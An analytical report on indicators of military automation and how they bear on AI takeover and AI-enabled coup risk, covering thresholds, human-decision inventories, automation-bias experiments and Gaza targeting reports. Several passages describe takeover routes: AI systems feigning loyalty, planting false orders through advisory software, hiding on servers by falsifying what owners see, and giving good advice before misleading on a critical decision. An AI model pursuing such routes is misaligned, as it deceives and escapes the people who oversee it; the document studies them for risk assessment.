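# Indicators for Tracking Military Automation and the Risk of AI Takeover

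## Why the automation of armed forces matters for AI takeover

Military automation is the transfer of military work, such as targeting and repair, from people to machines. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for the British parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, reports that for more than twenty years, armed forces have used air defence systems that respond to an incoming missile faster than any operator could. Newer software sorts through drone footage, suggests targets and steers vehicles. Most of the public debate about military automation concerns the laws of war and who is accountable for a machine's mistakes.

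A more speculative worry is that an AI system that sought power against human wishes could use automated forces to take and hold it. Soldiers, mechanics and workers in shell factories can all refuse orders. As machines take over their jobs, fewer people would be able to stop such a takeover by refusing to take part.

### AI takeover and AI-enabled coups

AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the most important decisions, against the will of the humans who previously held it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses the term for AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity. He sets aside the case where the world grows too complex for people to steer. He uses "disenfranchisement" for the loss that most writers on takeover have in mind, in which humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation. A human dictatorship,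 however bad, doesn't meet this definition because the dictator still has that influence.

Bales lays out the usual argument for why an AI system would try to take over. It starts from the claim that some systems will pursue goals. Money, technology and control over others help with almost any goal, so many such systems would have a reason to acquire them. And nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system's goals include respect for people. Bales thinks this argument is far from decisive, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. He cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who finds the existential threat ridiculous, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and take the threat seriously.

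Bales supposes in that argument that by the time AI systems seek power, people will already have embedded them in military and economic systems. This premise is much easier to check than the rest. We can measure, if awkwardly, how much control over military force people have already given to software, whereas it is very hard to measure whether a future system will seek power.

AI takeover differs from an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize a state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes four ways to do this with military AI:

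- the armed forces field systems built to obey one leader
- a developer plants a hidden loyalty in them
- an attacker hacks them
- someone builds a new automated force in secret

Every coup route except the secret build-up requires the military to have already deployed such systems widely. These routes would mostly still work if the plotter were an AI system with its own aims instead of a human, which is why research on coups is useful for studying takeover. The difference is who holds power at the end, but Forethought notes that a human plotter might win by relying on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and then lose everything to them.

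### Refusal as a check on force

Armed force has always required many people to cooperate. As Forethought points out, even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and a workforce to produce, and this dependence spreads power. A few battalions have been enough for a coup where the plotters could keep other units from intervening, but the plotters must still persuade, deceive or frighten a thousand people or more, any of whom might reveal the plot. Building a private army also takes many people and a long time, and others notice.

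In a recent case, South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he lift it. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes how a colonel in the Capital Defense Command refused three times to let special forces helicopters into Seoul's airspace because the mission had no clear objective. His refusals delayed the helicopters by more than 40 minutes. At the Assembly, a brigade commander kept the live ammunition in his own possession and ordered his troops to avoid contact with civilians.

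Soldiers' reluctance was only part of the reason the Assembly was able to vote. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* recounts that lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and that the Assembly passed its resolution within two and a half hours of the declaration. Some troops broke windows and entered the main building. In the ruling that removed Yoon from office, the Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to "the passive performance of duties by military and police forces", as translated in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. The colonel's 40-minute delay probably mattered a good deal in so short a time, though we can't know what would have happened without it.

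Civilians can also refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, German workers held a general strike against the Kapp Putsch, an attempt to overthrow the government in Berlin, and the putsch collapsed within five days. Forethought expects such strikes to lose their force once AI can do the strikers' work.

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is an imperfect check, so even a fully human army is not safe. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which too few people with weapons refused. Refusal also depends on people noticing that something is wrong. Forethought imagines a coup in which plotters hack the advisory software that most officers rely on and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has already succeeded. An AI system acting for itself could try the same thing, or forge orders, and get cooperation from people who would refuse if they knew an AI was behind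 the request.

Military AI might be able to refuse orders in place of human soldiers. Forethought recommends that it obey the law, come from several independent suppliers, and never be put in large numbers under one person's command. These measures would restore some of the protection against a human plotter that automation removes. They would help less against AI takeover because they rely on AI systems behaving well, which is what is in doubt, although systems from separate suppliers might not all misbehave at once.

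Low military automation makes only one route to AI takeover harder. An AI system might still gain control through wealth, technology or politics without needing an army.

### The people in one operation

Drones need many people to operate them, even though they are called "unmanned." Creech Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft) rejects the idea that these aircraft need less manpower, and says each round-the-clock patrol requires nearly 200 airmen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the number at about 170 for the Predator and Reaper, two armed American surveillance drones. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the patrols draw on more than 30 career fields, including weather forecasting. These figures date from roughly the mid-2010s or earlier, but they help trace where people are involved in a drone operation.

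The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) shows 55 maintainers at the launch airfield, along with four pilots and four sensor operators who handle takeoff and landing. Once the aircraft is in the air, a crew at a distant control centre takes over. The centre needs ten pilots and ten sensor operators to cover 24 hours.

The drone's camera picks up a vehicle. Some analysts watch the video and others check intercepted signals to work out whose vehicle it is. A commander decides whether to strike. The pilot releases the missile, and analysts check the footage to see what it hit. The aircraft flies home, the local crew lands it, and maintainers inspect it, make any repairs, refuel it and load a new missile. People in a factory built that missile, and somebody drove or flew it in from a depot.

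Software can already do parts of this work. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology describes drones that identify and track targets by themselves, and a British trial in 2020 in which one operator controlled a swarm of twenty. That ratio understates the staff a swarm needs, because it leaves out everyone who repairs and supplies the drones. Analysis looks especially exposed to automation. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that each patrol by the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, took around 260 people, about 160 of them imagery analysts. Project Maven, an American military programme, applies AI to that kind of work.

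Refusals take effect at different speeds. If the commander or the pilot refuses, the attack doesn't happen. If the maintainers walk out, an aircraft already in the air can finish its patrol, and problems begin with the next flight or the one after. A walkout at the missile factory might not affect the front until the depots run low. Human dependence is the degree to which a force stops working if people refuse to cooperate. Headcount is a poor measure of it, because two air forces could have the same number of staff even though one could fly for a month without most of them and the other could not fly the next day.

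### Who decides, on paper and in practice

Writers on military AI classify systems by a person's role in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system has started. The British Brimstone missile fits the last description when its operators program it to search an area they have chosen and strike the vehicles it finds there. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes that one system can run in several modes. Analysts can therefore misclassify a weapon if they label the hardware rather than the way it is used.

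All three terms describe formal arrangements. Suppose targeting software proposes a strike and an officer must press a key to approve it. The officer has twenty seconds, sees only a symbol on a map and a confidence score, and must justify every rejection to a superior. A human is in the loop, but probably decides little. Control is nominal when the rules require a person to decide, and effective when that person has the time, information and power to decide otherwise.

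The colonel in Seoul had effective control because the helicopters needed permission to enter and had to wait for an answer, and the colonel could see that they lacked a clear objective. An automated airspace system that cleared any flight with valid military codes would have let them through at the first request, perhaps with an officer still listed as responsible.

A mechanic has no formal say in whether a strike goes ahead, but can prevent the next one by refusing to work on the aircraft. Counting only formal decision points would miss this power, so an analyst has to look at labor as well as decisions.

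### Indicators and thresholds

Short of a mutiny, nobody can directly observe how a force would behave if its people refused to cooperate. Analysts therefore use indicators, which are quantities or events they can observe repeatedly as evidence of a condition they cannot observe. For example, if the number of maintainers per aircraft falls year after year while the fleet flies as much as before, the air force probably depends less on people. However, it may have hired contractors whom the figure leaves out.

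A threshold is the level of automation above which an analyst judges that automated force would materially help an AI takeover. Two analysts can agree on every maintenance figure and still set very different thresholds. One might choose a few automated battalions, the other an automated army that also does its own repairs. Better data would settle a dispute over the figures but not one over the threshold, which depends on how each analyst thinks a takeover would happen.

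Six kinds of measure bear on the question:

- decisions and weapons: which functions still need a person's approval, and what weapons do without one
- networks: how many sensors, weapons and command systems common software can reach
- factories: how much human labor it takes to make munitions and weapons
- maintenance: how much it takes to keep equipment working
- budgets: what governments pay for
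- doctrine: what policy, law and military organisation permit or prepare for

Budgets and doctrine tend to be leading indicators of military automation, meaning that they change before the automation they warn of. For example, MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the United States plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027. Leading indicators give more time to respond, but they also produce false alarms, because plans slip and governments cancel programmes. A count of autonomous weapons in service is a lagging indicator, which changes only after the automation has happened. It is harder to dispute, and its main use is to confirm what has happened and test whether earlier warnings were accurate.

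Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the condition the analyst is tracking. The same count of weapons in service is a lagging indicator of automation but, if the argument about refusal is right, would be a leading indicator of takeover. A lagging indicator of takeover is nearly worthless as a warning, because people could do little once AI systems had gained permanent control.

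## Deciding which level of automation counts as dangerous

There is no agreed percentage of automation above which a military becomes dangerous. Writers on AI takeover give rougher quantities, such as a few battalions of robots or a few thousand workers whom AI can't do without. Their answers fall into four main positions:

- Military automation becomes dangerous once machines can replace the people a plotter needs to seize one country.
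- It becomes dangerous once AI systems can run and repair everything they depend on without people.
- It is dangerous even while people do the fighting, if they act on advice or orders from AI software.
- The level hardly matters, because an AI system could win through hacking, persuasion or biological weapons.

### Enough machines to seize one country

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say they think partial automation could be enough for a coup. They argue that established democracies seldom face military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. With robots that fully replace soldiers, a plotter would not need to recruit soldiers. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so one could happen while most of the army is still human.

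They have in mind machines far more advanced than those in service in April 2025, when they judged that existing military systems were neither autonomous enough nor common enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. Many autonomous weapons are also poorly suited to a coup. A drone that can destroy a tank can threaten a parliament, but it can't search the building or arrest a minister.

How many machines one person can direct matters more than how many there are. Forethought describes two ways control could become concentrated without anyone planning a coup. In one, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and officials rushing to keep up with a rival never settle what the robots should do when his orders break the law. In the other, AI from a single company designs most of the military's systems and reuses the same software across them. An attacker who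 finds one flaw could then disable some of the machines and use the rest.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a version with no human plotter. A country builds a vast robot army to compete with the United States and is delighted with it, but the robots then take over. People have already built the army that the AI systems would otherwise need to acquire.

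Forethought's rule that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup in effect sets a threshold, but it doesn't specify a number. Enforcing it would mean either passing orders through several officials in the normal hierarchy or requiring approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Forethought also wants governments to use the best AI hacking tools to find weaknesses in critical systems before deploying military AI widely, and to oversee AI-driven weapons research closely so that nobody can build a private force.

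These rules would be hard to write. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. A robot that refused illegal orders would have to judge legality for itself, perhaps in a constitutional crisis where the courts and the president disagree about what the law is. Forethought admits it isn't clear how AI should handle such cases.

To check whether a country has reached the coup threshold, an analyst can group its automated units by who could direct them. Suppose a country has 3,000 armed ground robots in six brigades of 500, each under its own commander. On the organisation chart, the largest group under one person's control is 500. But if all six brigades install software updates from one contractor without inspecting them, whoever controls the updates might control all 3,000. The analyst would then ask whether 3,000 robots could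 hold the capital's main government buildings, airports and communications for several days.

### Whether a small automated force could beat a large human one

A few battalions are enough for a coup only while other units hold back. Successful coups often end before most of the army has fought. Commanders elsewhere wait to see who is winning, and plotters try to convince them that the outcome is already settled.

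Robots would make it easier to seize power. They wouldn't leak the plan beforehand, they could all move at the same moment, and they wouldn't avoid confrontation the way many of the South Korean troops did at the National Assembly in 2024.

Robots used in a coup might also provoke more resistance than human soldiers would. Soldiers are often reluctant to fire on other soldiers, and would probably be less reluctant to fire on machines. Officers who might tolerate a familiar general as ruler have much less reason to tolerate an AI system. This is one reason to expect such a system to work through a human figurehead. Nobody has attempted a coup with robots, so these are informed guesses.

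If the rest of the army does intervene, the size of the automated force matters again. A few battalions would have to win very quickly or stop their opponents from fighting. Hacking might stop them, since a loyal human crew can't use an aircraft whose software has locked them out. An analyst should therefore compare the automated force with the forces that could still fight after a cyber attack, which may be much smaller than the full army.

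Holding power is harder than seizing it. Robots need electricity, spare parts and ammunition, and a general strike like the one against the Kapp Putsch could cut these off. Replacing the strikers with AI workers would take far more automation than replacing a few battalions. A human dictator could instead win over mechanics and power station engineers after the coup. An AI system might also get their help by paying them, threatening them or hiding that they work for an AI.

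The claim that a small automated force could beat a large human one is fairly plausible for the first day or two, if the larger force hesitates or can't communicate. It's much less plausible for the months afterwards. Because AI takeover means lasting control, an analyst who uses this threshold should check separately whether the force could seize the capital and how long it could keep operating without willing human help.

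### AI that can keep itself running

Cotra (2026) sets a far higher threshold in *Self-sufficient AI*. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and has a professional interest in whether they could take over the world. Her milestone is a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to maintain power stations and data centres. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house them.

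The milestone depends on what people let AI do as well as on what it can do. As Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, AI that could run power stations if given the robots might still not meet the milestone because people hadn't handed the stations over. She expects this gap to last no more than a couple of years, because she thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate once AI can do the work.

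The American research institute RAND arrived at a related condition in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it using nuclear war, disease and climate change:

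- Firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors.
- A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves.
- A few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases would make the Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, however, the report concedes that it's unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

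Vermeer concludes that AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems such as missile launch systems or chemical plants, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing the survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

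Lasting that long is a weaker requirement than Cotra's. A data centre with stored fuel and spare parts might outlast every human survivor without making a new chip. An analyst who borrows the phrase "without humans" from either source should therefore specify how long, such as a month, five years or forever.

A larger problem is that both conditions come from thinking about extinction. An AI system would need to operate without human labor if it killed everyone, but not if it ruled over people and kept them working. Cotra accepts that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on humans for important physical tasks, and she warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before taking precautions. Self-sufficiency is therefore a late threshold, and a military could be dangerous before reaching it.

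Self-sufficient AI may also be a long way off. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says it is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He recalls writing six years earlier that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, but although the robots worked well, they still aren't widespread.

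Two of Lee's arguments apply directly to armed forces. The first is that a robot isn't economically viable if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. A robot battalion with that fault might need nearly one mechanic for every soldier it replaced. The second is that some of the knowledge needed to run an industry is unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, restarting the factories could take decades, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Neither Lee nor Cotra can settle this yet, but robot repair records would be good evidence on the first argument.

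Cotra also suggests that analysts could track from year to year how many people AI still needs. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She worries most about that number falling to thousands or hundreds, because an AI system could then get by with a few people whom it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, since a mine in Chile needs someone on site for the one percent of the work that robots can't do.

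The same count would work for an army. A force can be dangerous even if it still needs some people. If an automated brigade needs only thirty technicians, a takeover requires the cooperation of only thirty people, and a plotter can bribe or threaten that many.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three levels of automation by how removing the people or the machines would affect output. At adequacy, machines could produce at least some output without people. At parity, removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output.

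To illustrate the definitions, suppose an air base normally flies 100 drone missions a week. The figures below describe its output after a year without the missing people or systems, which is long enough for any stockpiles to run out.

| Level | Missions a week without people | Missions a week without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 40 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 10 |

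A short trial can make a base look far more independent than it is. A base full of fuelled and armed drones might launch 60 missions in its first week without people and none by the third month. Even a base that passed the yearlong test would depend on people if its missiles and spare parts came from factories with human workers.

Cotra comes closest to naming a percentage, but for AI research rather than the military. She counts that research as fully automated if firing a leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent, a figure she calls pretty arbitrary. She expects every country to rely on an entirely automated military only by the time AI reaches supremacy in producing AI, including its chips and power stations. She thinks AI systems could by then take over trivially if they wanted to. If she is right, an analyst who waited for fully automated militaries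 would raise the alarm far too late.

### People who carry out an AI system's orders

Software might direct soldiers long before robots could replace them. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces, through which they are told exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do all human work cost-effectively, though he hopes people wouldn't accept it. An army might accept it sooner than most groups, because soldiers are used to following instructions by radio.

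In Forethought's scenario of a coup through hacked advisory software, the military has not fully automated its forces and can choose among several outside suppliers of AI advice. Most personnel use the same product because it is better than the others. Buying from several suppliers gives little protection if everyone consults the same one.

Forethought presents this as a way to assist an ordinary coup, not as a threshold. It should be one because it means that a military with few robots isn't necessarily safe. Advisory software that the South Korean colonel trusted could have given him a clear objective for the helicopters' mission and a convincing intelligence summary. He would have kept all his formal authority but might have let the helicopters through.

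The weakness of this route is that it leaves in place people who can change their minds. Officers can telephone each other or go and see what is happening. A lie about who controls the capital might go undetected for a night, which could be long enough for a coup, but to keep control, the AI system would have to deceive people for years or use the time it had gained to replace them. Trusted software is probably easier to obtain than a robot army but less dependable once people become suspicious.

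People might also give up control knowingly. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi expects them to grant AI more and more power voluntarily until it controls the future. A willing handover is not yet a takeover, because nobody has lost power against their will. It would become one if people tried to take their power back and couldn't.

To check this threshold, an analyst would find out what share of commanders rely on one system, and whether they can confirm an order through a channel the system doesn't control. The rate at which officers reject the software's advice is hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean either that they trust it blindly or that the advice is good. Exercises would show which is true. If the organisers plant a false order and 90 of 100 officers carry it out without checking, those officers have little effective control.

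### Takeover without an automated army

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems with no bodies and merely human-level skills could still defeat humanity. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate to do so. The core of his case is a calculation about numbers. Suppose it takes 10³⁰ computing operations to train such a system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy:

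10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included. The copies could then earn money and rent computers to run more copies. Karnofsky took the inputs for this estimate from the range in an earlier forecast by Cotra and assumed that the technology would arrive around 2036, so the 300 million figure is an illustration of scale.

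Karnofsky thinks the AI systems could find somewhere to run where people couldn't switch off their servers. They might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or use a company's servers while falsifying what the company sees, so that the servers appear to be doing its work. They could then develop biological weapons, break into computer systems around the world and set up robots to manufacture military equipment. He expects AI to operate military drones and aircraft eventually, but says the danger doesn't strictly require it.

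Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AI systems work together. He uses it to dismiss the hope that rival companies' and governments' AI systems would keep each other in check. If systems from different developers had different aims, or reported each other to humans, 300 million copies would be much less formidable than if they all cooperated. The essay covers only whether an attack could succeed, not whether AI systems would attempt one.

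His scenario also includes an automated force, but the AI systems build it themselves instead of inheriting it from a government. Counts of weapons in national arsenals would miss it. Data on robots and factories might reveal it, if they covered more than the defence industry.

Other accounts involve less construction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) summarises experts' fears that a rogue AI system could develop biological or chemical weapons or cripple infrastructure with a massive cyber attack. In a RAND crisis exercise, participants had to advise the US President after investigators traced a cyber attack to uncontrolled AI agents. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies and militaries. The exercise shows that RAND's researchers consider such a crisis worth preparing for, but it isn't evidence that the agents would win.

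An AI system that can cause a disaster cannot necessarily take control. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an AI system able to make biological weapons that could kill most people would be in a position of mutually assured destruction with the superpowers. That might well deter governments from attacking its servers. But the nuclear powers have deterred one another for decades without any of them governing the rest, so the AI system would still have to use its threat to make people obey. If it carried out the threat, it would kill the people who kept its power stations running. A self-sufficient AI system could make the threat more credibly because it could survive without them.

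Military automation could still matter despite these arguments. Karnofsky himself notes that if AI systems already operated many drones and other weapons, defending a piece of territory could be pretty straightforward for them. An AI system capable of hacking would also be in a stronger position if there were an automated army to hack.

### Conditions an analyst can check

An analyst can collect data without first deciding which of these writers is right. It is more useful to report where a country stands on each threshold, since someone who expects a sudden coup needs different figures from someone who expects a slow accumulation of robots. Reliance on AI advice will probably become dangerous first because it requires only software and people who trust it. A few automated battalions would come later and full self-sufficiency later still, though a country that could build robots quickly might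 soon go from a few battalions to self-sufficiency.

| Threshold | Observable condition | Section that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace the people needed to seize one country | One person, supplier or intruder could direct enough automated units to hold the capital's main sites for several days | Counting the military functions that still need a human decision; Rating the autonomy of weapons in service; Measuring how many weapons and data systems one network can reach |
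| AI can operate and maintain itself without people | Weapons production and military operations continue for a stated period with no human labor; until then, the number of people they cannot do without | Measuring automation in munitions and weapons factories; Measuring the human labor that keeps equipment working |
| AI directs forces made up of people | Most commanders rely on one system, cannot confirm its orders independently, and fail to catch false orders in exercises | Counting the military functions that still need a human decision; Measuring how many weapons and data systems one network can reach; Reading changes in doctrine, policy and law |
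| No military automation is necessary | No military condition to check; the evidence concerns AI systems' abilities in hacking, persuasion and biology | None; What the indicators can and cannot show covers the resulting blind spot |

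## Counting the military functions that still need a human decision

To assess how far a force depends on people, an analyst can start with an inventory of functions, which lists the jobs the force must do to operate and what people still contribute to each. The inventory helps show how many people would have to cooperate before the force could act, and whose refusal would stop it.

### Building the inventory

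A fighting unit has to sense, identify, choose targets, approve fire, move, supply, repair and command. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) list more specific tasks for which militaries use AI, or soon may, including processing intelligence, nominating targets, steering a weapon after it loses contact with its operator, controlling swarms, planning logistics, developing tactics and doing office work. They object to grouping all of these together as "AI", because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another.

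An analyst can build the inventory in five steps:

1. Choose one unit, one type of mission and one period. A brigade might require approval for every shot on patrol but let its air defences fire by themselves during a missile attack.
2. Divide the mission into functions until one description of the human role fits each. "Moving" may need separate entries for flying a drone and for driving the truck that carries it.
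3. Code the human role. Either a person does the work, or software does it with a person in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop.
4. Record how many people work on the function, how many decisions it involves each day, and what happens if nobody acts.
5. Ask a second analyst to code the same evidence independently. If the two disagree about three functions out of ten, the inventory can't show that automation rose by one function over the past year.

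Manuals and doctrine are the usual evidence for the formal human role. Exercise reports, accident investigations and interviews are better evidence of what staff actually do, but they are harder to get. An inventory built from public documents will therefore tend to overstate human control. New targeting doctrine can also change how a function is coded even when the equipment stays the same.

Some products belong in several rows. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform sold by the American software company Palantir, as combining data from satellites, radar and social media, tracking vehicles and buildings, and answering questions in plain English. An analyst should enter it under both sensing and identifying, and assess its reach across many units separately, as a question about networks.

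The inventory should also cover supply and repair, since software took over parts of this work early. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that American forces were using an AI planning tool for logistics in the 1990s, and that militaries now use AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance.

### One force, three fractions

The drone brigade in this table is hypothetical. People perform three of its ten functions themselves, and a fourth has a person in the loop. In the other six, software makes the decisions, and people either monitor it or take no part.

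| Function | Human role | People | Decisions a day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Watching sensor feeds | On the loop | 10 | 50,000 |
| Identifying vehicles | On the loop | 10 | 8,000 |
| Choosing targets | On the loop | 5 | 400 |
| Approving fire | In the loop | 15 | 100 |
| Flying drones | On the loop | 20 | 40,000 |
| Guiding weapons to the target | Out of the loop | 0 | 90 |
| Ordering supplies | On the loop | 5 | 510 |
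| Delivering supplies | Person does it | 120 | 300 |
| Repairing equipment | Person does it | 200 | 590 |
| Commanding | Person does it | 15 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **400** | **100,000** |

How much of this brigade still needs a human decision? There are at least three answers:

- **By function:** 4 of 10, or 40 percent.
- **By personnel:** 350 of 400 people work in those four functions, or 87.5 percent.
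- **By decision:** people make 1,000 of the 100,000 daily decisions, or 1 percent.

An official who wanted to reassure the public could quote the second figure, and a campaigner could quote the third. The official could even say 100 percent, because a person approves every strike.

Each fraction can also change when the brigade hasn't. If the analyst splits flying into takeoff, cruise and landing, the brigade has twelve functions and the first fraction drops to 33 percent. If the sensor software examines every image twice, the third fraction falls by about a third, although people make as many decisions as before.

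The personnel fraction can even move in the wrong direction. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, for targeting. With twenty people, the corps performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. If ten officers had approved fire in each cell, their share of the staff would have risen from under 1 percent to 50 percent, suggesting far more human involvement even though the staff had shrunk by about 99 percent.

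The most useful figure for assessing takeover risk is usually the number of people whose cooperation is needed, which depends on how long the force has to operate. Someone who wants to use the hypothetical brigade for one night needs only the commanders and the people who approve fire, because the drones are probably already fuelled and armed. That is 30 people, or perhaps 10 if they work in three shifts and only one shift is needed. Keeping the brigade running for months would also require the 320 people who deliver supplies and repair equipment.

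Some changes are also clearer in these numbers than in the fractions. If robots replaced 180 of the 200 repairers, the brigade would still need a human decision in 40 percent of its functions, and the personnel fraction would fall only from 87.5 to 77 percent. But the number of repairers who could ground the drones by walking out would fall by 90 percent. Analysts should publish the whole table and use the same list of functions every year, so that readers can calculate the fraction they need.

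### How often people follow wrong advice

The brigade's table lists 15 people who approve fire, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a bad target. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice that deserves trust.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, judging by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied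 whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Among those advised by AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but the measure includes people who switched because the advice was right, so more switching doesn't always mean more bias.

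Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These rates are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. When the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and skill in the practice rounds.

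Both groups also kept their own answer despite correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. The trial numbers cast doubt on this. The public sample had 702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions:

702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 trials

The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice. Many participants had presumably already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so the 45 percent figure probably overstates aversion considerably. The paper acknowledges that some people may have been confident in their first answer.

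The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but the experiment can't establish that. The public took the survey three years earlier, and the cadets were already better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent. The cadets were also students looking at a screen, with no superior demanding more targets. Every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made bad advice easier to resist than it would be for an officer who sees the software's answer first.

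The experiment didn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. An AI system could exploit these errors by withholding an alarm so that soldiers miss something.

Better software can make the human check weaker. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An AI system with aims of its own could exploit this by giving excellent advice for a year and then bad advice on a critical decision. The experiments can't show how well people would resist such a system, because the wrong advice in them came at random.

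### The reports from Gaza

The best-known claims that human review had become a formality concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, a system he said the Israeli army used to mark people as suspected militants. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source said that human staff were a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds checking only that a target was male before authorising a bombing.

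According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and its list reportedly reached 37,000 names at one point. Intelligence officers reportedly knew that Lavender was only 90 percent accurate. The sources are anonymous, and Fortune says it couldn't verify their accounts. The Conversation cites another Israeli intelligence officer, who told Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

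In a reply to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said the tool was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

The reply and the reports could both be partly true, since a directive can require careful checks that tired officers don't carry out. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says the reported haste probably came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* claims that the targeting systems could generate more targets in a day than people could in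 a year.

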